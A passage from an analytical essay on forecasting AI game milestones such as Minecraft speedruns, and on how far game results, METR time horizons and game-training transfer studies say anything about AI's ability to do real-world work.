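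4. Get another date from a crossing time or the capability index. If the dates disagree, widen the range to include both, unless there is a good reason to reject one.
5. Multiply the chance that the milestone is feasible by the chance that someone will demonstrate it.
6. Give probabilities for definite deadlines so that others can score the forecast.

For Minecraft speedruns, halving times of two to seven months give these starting ranges for feasibility:

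| Conditions | Starting result | Human record | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen seed and route; game data and commands | 8 min 43 s | About 1 min 30 s on a chosen seed | February 2027 to March 2028 |
| Random seed; game data and commands | 27 h 14 min | 6 min 36 s | February 2028 to June 2031 |
| Random seed; screen, keyboard and mouse | No completion | 6 min 36 s | None yet; probably later than with game data |

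The first range may be too early because Malde's run used Peaceful difficulty. Both ranges cover only uncertainty about the halving time, so a sensible forecast would put substantial probability outside them. For the random-seed run with game data, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that it is feasible by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance that, if so, a team would try it and publish by then. That would imply a 30% chance of a published result by that date.

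## What game results say about real-world work

If an AI matches the Minecraft speedrun record in 2029, people will reasonably ask whether it can also do their jobs. How much the record should change their minds depends on how likely it would have been even if AI couldn't do those jobs. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that today's general models can handle a given kind of office work, and then a specialist agent wins a game championship. The win was just as likely if general models can't do the work, so the estimate should stay at 30%. Suppose instead that a general model does something in a game that is three times as likely if models can do the work as if they can't. The odds then rise from 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 to about 1.29, which is a 56% chance.

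Nobody knows the true ratio for any game result, but we can get some idea of which results have a ratio well above 1 from tests of practical work and from experiments that train models on games and test them elsewhere.

### Work measured in human hours

The research group METR developed the time horizon as a measure of AI capability. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

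If h is the model's horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, β averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks, so each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 14% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, would be about five times shorter than its 50% horizon.

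The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. The Gemini team took 27 hours to kill the Ender Dragon, but that doesn't give Gemini a 27-hour horizon. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The same reasoning applies to 1,000 runs of *Slay the Spire*.

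### Why computer use lagged

In 2025, METR used scores from nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in other domains.

| Domain | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate, about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
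| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

If the typical horizon for software was about 100 minutes, the horizon for computer use was between 1 and 2.5 minutes. A model that could often finish a programming task that takes a person an hour would then fail about half the time at a computer-use task that takes a person two minutes.

Inaccurate mouse clicks may partly explain the short horizon on computer use. They caused 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. They probably don't explain the equally short horizon on WebArena, a test of website use in which models can read a page's underlying structure. The computer-use estimate is also rough, because METR had only overall scores from OSWorld. It assumed the usual value of β and worked out which horizon would produce each score.

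There is a similar gap in Minecraft between general models that play through a software library and those that play from the screen. A game result obtained through a software library is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can use ordinary office software.

METR couldn't estimate a time horizon for video because a video's length barely predicts how hard the questions about it are. Games seem to have the same problem. Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, which takes a person about 25 hours. Yet the best general model tested on PlayerBench, a set of web games from Jiang and colleagues, completed only 41% of tasks. The median human attempt at those tasks lasts about one minute on easy ones and six minutes on very hard ones. The limit of 100 actions per task may explain some of the model's failures, but finishing a 25-hour game still doesn't show that a model has a 25-hour horizon.

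### The figures in late 2026

METR (2026) reports that the best horizon in its first set of measurements doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It also announced a larger set of tasks, but by spring 2026 some models could complete nearly all of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours) and about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Their 80% horizons were only 70 minutes and 3.1 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes a METR researcher calling the measurements "extremely noisy".

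METR therefore added much longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that models including Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

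Computer use has improved a lot too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that its tasks take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original version. The 40 minutes is Astra's time rather than a human's, so it isn't a time horizon. If the computer-use horizon has doubled every four months since March 2025, it should now be about 30 to 90 minutes. That would still be far below the working week reported for METR's tasks.

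### Why eight hours isn't a working day

METR gives three reasons why a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of someone's job:

1. The horizon reflects what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time. An experienced employee, who knows the project and the people involved, could do much more.
2. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and horizons in other kinds of work could differ enormously.
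3. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

Email is an example of the first reason. A model can write a good email in seconds, but Epoch AI points out in an essay on METR's first results that the model may lack information such as whether the user wants the job on offer, or what the user and the sender agreed over lunch. Improving the model's writing won't provide that information.

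The November tests provide some evidence for the third reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but both require judgment about what is worth doing, which games rarely test.

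In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is growing. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing much shorter time horizons on real research. At OpenAI, he writes, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If he is right, even software tests that closely resemble the job overstate what AI can do in it, and card game results should count for less as evidence about real-world work.

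### The case for games

The best argument for using games is that learning a complicated game and learning a job both require someone to work things out from scratch. Epoch AI built its *Earthborne Rangers* test on this idea. A model that could do this wouldn't need to be good at a job on its first day, because it could learn from its mistakes. It could also pick up dangerous skills after its developer had finished testing it, so Epoch considers this kind of learning important for safety as well as for the economy.

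This argument covers only part of what people learn at work. A player who loses too many cards to fatigue sees the effect in the same game day, whereas a manager who hires the wrong person may not find out for a year, and may never know how the other candidate would have done. Still, a model that couldn't improve at a board game over ten playthroughs would probably struggle to learn a job by doing it. Epoch's flat learning curves in July were therefore informative, and the modest gains in October are a reason for some people to change their minds.

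Another argument is that models that are better in general also tend to be better at games. Anthropic's small, medium and large models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, made average progress of 40.9%, 47.9% and 58.9% on PlayerBench. Jiang and colleagues tested 14 general models on both PlayerBench and GameWorld, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.74, where 1 would mean that the models finished in the same order. The two tests therefore seem to measure some shared ability, though this comparison can't show how much of it is useful outside games. The rankings also differed widely for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came fourth of the 14 on GameWorld and eleventh on PlayerBench.

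Game scores can also become a less reliable guide to real-world work when someone trains a model on games. Game2Player-9B, a small model that Jiang and colleagues trained this way, scored 53.1% on GameWorld, ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5's 47.0%. It would be very surprising if that training had also made it a better office assistant than Haiku. A game score is therefore a better sign of general ability when the model's developer wasn't trying to raise it, but outsiders usually can't check whether the developer was.

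### The case against

Games are unusually favourable settings for AI. The goal is usually clear, and the player can see at once whether an attack worked. A failed run takes a few minutes and uses some computing. AlphaDefect could play millions of practice runs because losing a card game harms nobody, whereas a trainee nurse can't practise that way because mistakes can harm patients.

METR makes a similar point about benchmarks in general. They are nearly always cheap to run and score, so AI systems can easily improve at them through reinforcement learning. METR therefore expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field. Open-ended play in Minecraft is an exception, but the best-known Minecraft results are about obtaining diamonds and defeating the dragon.

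Specialist skill also tends not to transfer outside its game. If an AlphaDefect network's skill doesn't even carry over to another character in the same game, there is no reason to expect it to help with accounting.

Chess is the best historical warning against judging AI's real-world abilities by its game results. In a calculation relayed by Epoch AI, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu found that a time-horizon study using only chess would have given AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, even though those systems couldn't write a paragraph. The calculation relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to hours, but its conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

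### What carries over from games

Claims that game skills "transfer" can mean three very different things.

Researchers often reuse a learning algorithm across tasks, as with DreamerV3 and Amber Eye, but each new task requires new training. To apply the algorithm to a job, they would need a simulation of the job, a way to score performance and a very large number of attempts. This is realistic for designing a computer chip but much less so for running a school.

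The second is that the trained network itself is useful in a new game. Luo and colleagues describe a study of networks trained on gameplay, using 120 combinations of data volume, model size and variety of game worlds. Early in training, the networks learned to use the controls, which helped them in many worlds. What they learned later helped only in the worlds they had trained on and similar ones.

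Game2Player fits this pattern. Its smaller, 4-billion-parameter version made 92.5% progress in *Give Up*, a platform game it had never trained on, compared with 12.3% before its game training. It had learned to choose how long to hold a key, which it did for 47% of its key presses, up from 1%. Keyboard and mouse skills could plausibly be useful in office software too, but Jiang and colleagues tested them only in games.

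Carrying experience from one world to another is harder. In MC-EvoBench, another test that Luo and colleagues describe, an agent could bring one thing it had produced in an earlier Minecraft world into a new one. Experience on related tasks did not reliably help, though the test used only five random seeds.

The third meaning is that training on games improves a model at something other than games. Several experiments have found gains of this kind:

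| Experiment | Training | Results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| *Play to Generalize* | Simple visual games, including *Snake* | Better at mathematics and other reasoning with images |
| *lmgame-Bench* | *Sokoban* or *Tetris* | Better at planning and simulated online shopping; no gain in school mathematics or database queries |
| *Game-RL* | Questions about game scenes | Better on general vision tests |
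| *Stratagem* | Games against itself, with extra rewards for general reasoning | Better at mathematics, general reasoning and code |

*Play to Generalize* (2025) provides good evidence that the gains are real, because its models received no mathematics problems during game training. The gains also varied by game, with *Snake* helping most on one visual reasoning test and a game about rotating objects helping more with geometry.

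*lmgame-Bench* (2025) seems to contradict this, since its models didn't get better at mathematics. But *lmgame-Bench* used GSM8K, a set of written word problems, while *Play to Generalize* used problems with pictures, so its models may have become better at interpreting diagrams. The different models and training methods could also explain the disagreement.

The online shopping result from *lmgame-Bench* comes closest to real work. Models trained on *Sokoban*, a box-pushing game, or on *Tetris* improved by at least 6% at WebShop, where a model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The gain is useful but small, and WebShop is a simulated website with a clear goal.

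Training on some games can bring only small gains even on other games. *Game-RL* (2025) reports improvements of 1.16% to 3.82% on games outside its training set, though its models also improved on every general vision test.

*Stratagem* (2026) suggests that training a model only to win games may not teach it general reasoning, because a trick that works in one game gets the same reward as reasoning that would work anywhere. Its method gives extra reward to games in which the model reasons abstractly, and its largest gains were in competition mathematics. These gains support the idea that games can teach general reasoning when training rewards it, but they don't show that winning more games makes a model a better reasoner.

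All four experiments tested models on short tasks with checkable results. The experiments make it more plausible that games can help train useful models, but a win at *Tetris* is still very weak evidence that a model can run a project.

### A birthday party and a wedding

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence allow an unusual comparison, because she predicted games and practical work on the same day with the same probabilities, about 80% for one task in each area and 20% for a harder one. She also included mathematics. These were her verdicts in August:

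| Area | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon like a typical ten-year-old: met | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far from met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad: met | Write a paper for a top journal or conference: arguably met |

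Planning the party includes finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering enough food and decorations within a budget. Cotra thought that AI seemed to have every skill needed, but she hadn't seen an AI do the whole job. She asked two models whether any AI had already done it. Claude Fable answered that one probably had, without anyone documenting it, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered that probably none had. She leaned towards Sol's answer.

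The wedding was much clearer. She thought people would pay for an AI that could plan one, and that she would certainly have heard about the first one that could. She expected weaknesses in reliability and judgment to cause serious problems in a project of that size.

Cotra judged AI progress to be a bit ahead of her expectations in games, roughly on track in logistics and well ahead in mathematics. This order fits the idea that AI improves fastest where success is easy to check. She acknowledges that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. This bias probably affects the Pokémon task more than the wedding task, since the game registers that a player has finished but nobody can write down everything that makes a wedding go well.

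The comparison is limited evidence because it covers only two tasks in each area. Publicity may also explain part of the difference. People want to watch a model finish Pokémon, so a developer has a reason to publish a video of it, but a parent who has a model order a piñata may not tell anyone. Cotra also suggests that an AI might be able to plan the party if someone spent more time and money setting it up than a children's party is worth. In that case, AI could already do the task, but nobody would have demonstrated it publicly.

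Her score depends on whether the party counts as feasible. If the wedding is still unmet at the end of the year, her logistics forecasts will average a Brier score of 0.04 if the party counts and 0.34 if it doesn't.

### Which game results matter

A game result is most informative about real-world work when a general model plays an unfamiliar game through ordinary controls after little practice. Few results meet all four conditions.

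| Result | General model | Unfamiliar game | Ordinary controls | Little practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and AlphaDefect | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini team's dragon kill | Yes | No, but a random world | No | Yes, the first run |
| Claude Fable 5 in *FireRed* | Yes | No | Yes | Number of attempts not published |
| Leading models in *Earthborne Rangers* | Yes | Probably | Text, as for the human players | Ten playthroughs |
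| GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes, unless it trained on similar games | Simple keys and clicks | Yes |

The results in the first row should barely change anyone's view of office work. They show what a team can achieve with a simulator, a score and a lot of practice, so they matter for the few jobs that offer all three. The dragon kill is moderate evidence that a general model can keep pursuing a distant goal and recover from disasters. *FireRed* is better evidence about how well a model can use a screen, though Fable started with information about much of the story. ARC-AGI-3 and *Earthborne Rangers* provide the most evidence about whether a model can learn something new.

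A strong result on unfamiliar games doesn't show that a model can do office work well. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's memory features, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, but anyone who had expected near-perfect office work because of the game score would have been badly wrong.

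Aggarwal and Welleck's 100 generated games come closest to meeting all four conditions, though each is too small to test performance on a long project. Astra passed most of the games when they paused for it, but few when they ran in real time. The paused result is more relevant to work such as filling in a spreadsheet, because office software mostly waits for its user, while the real-time result is more relevant to work such as driving.
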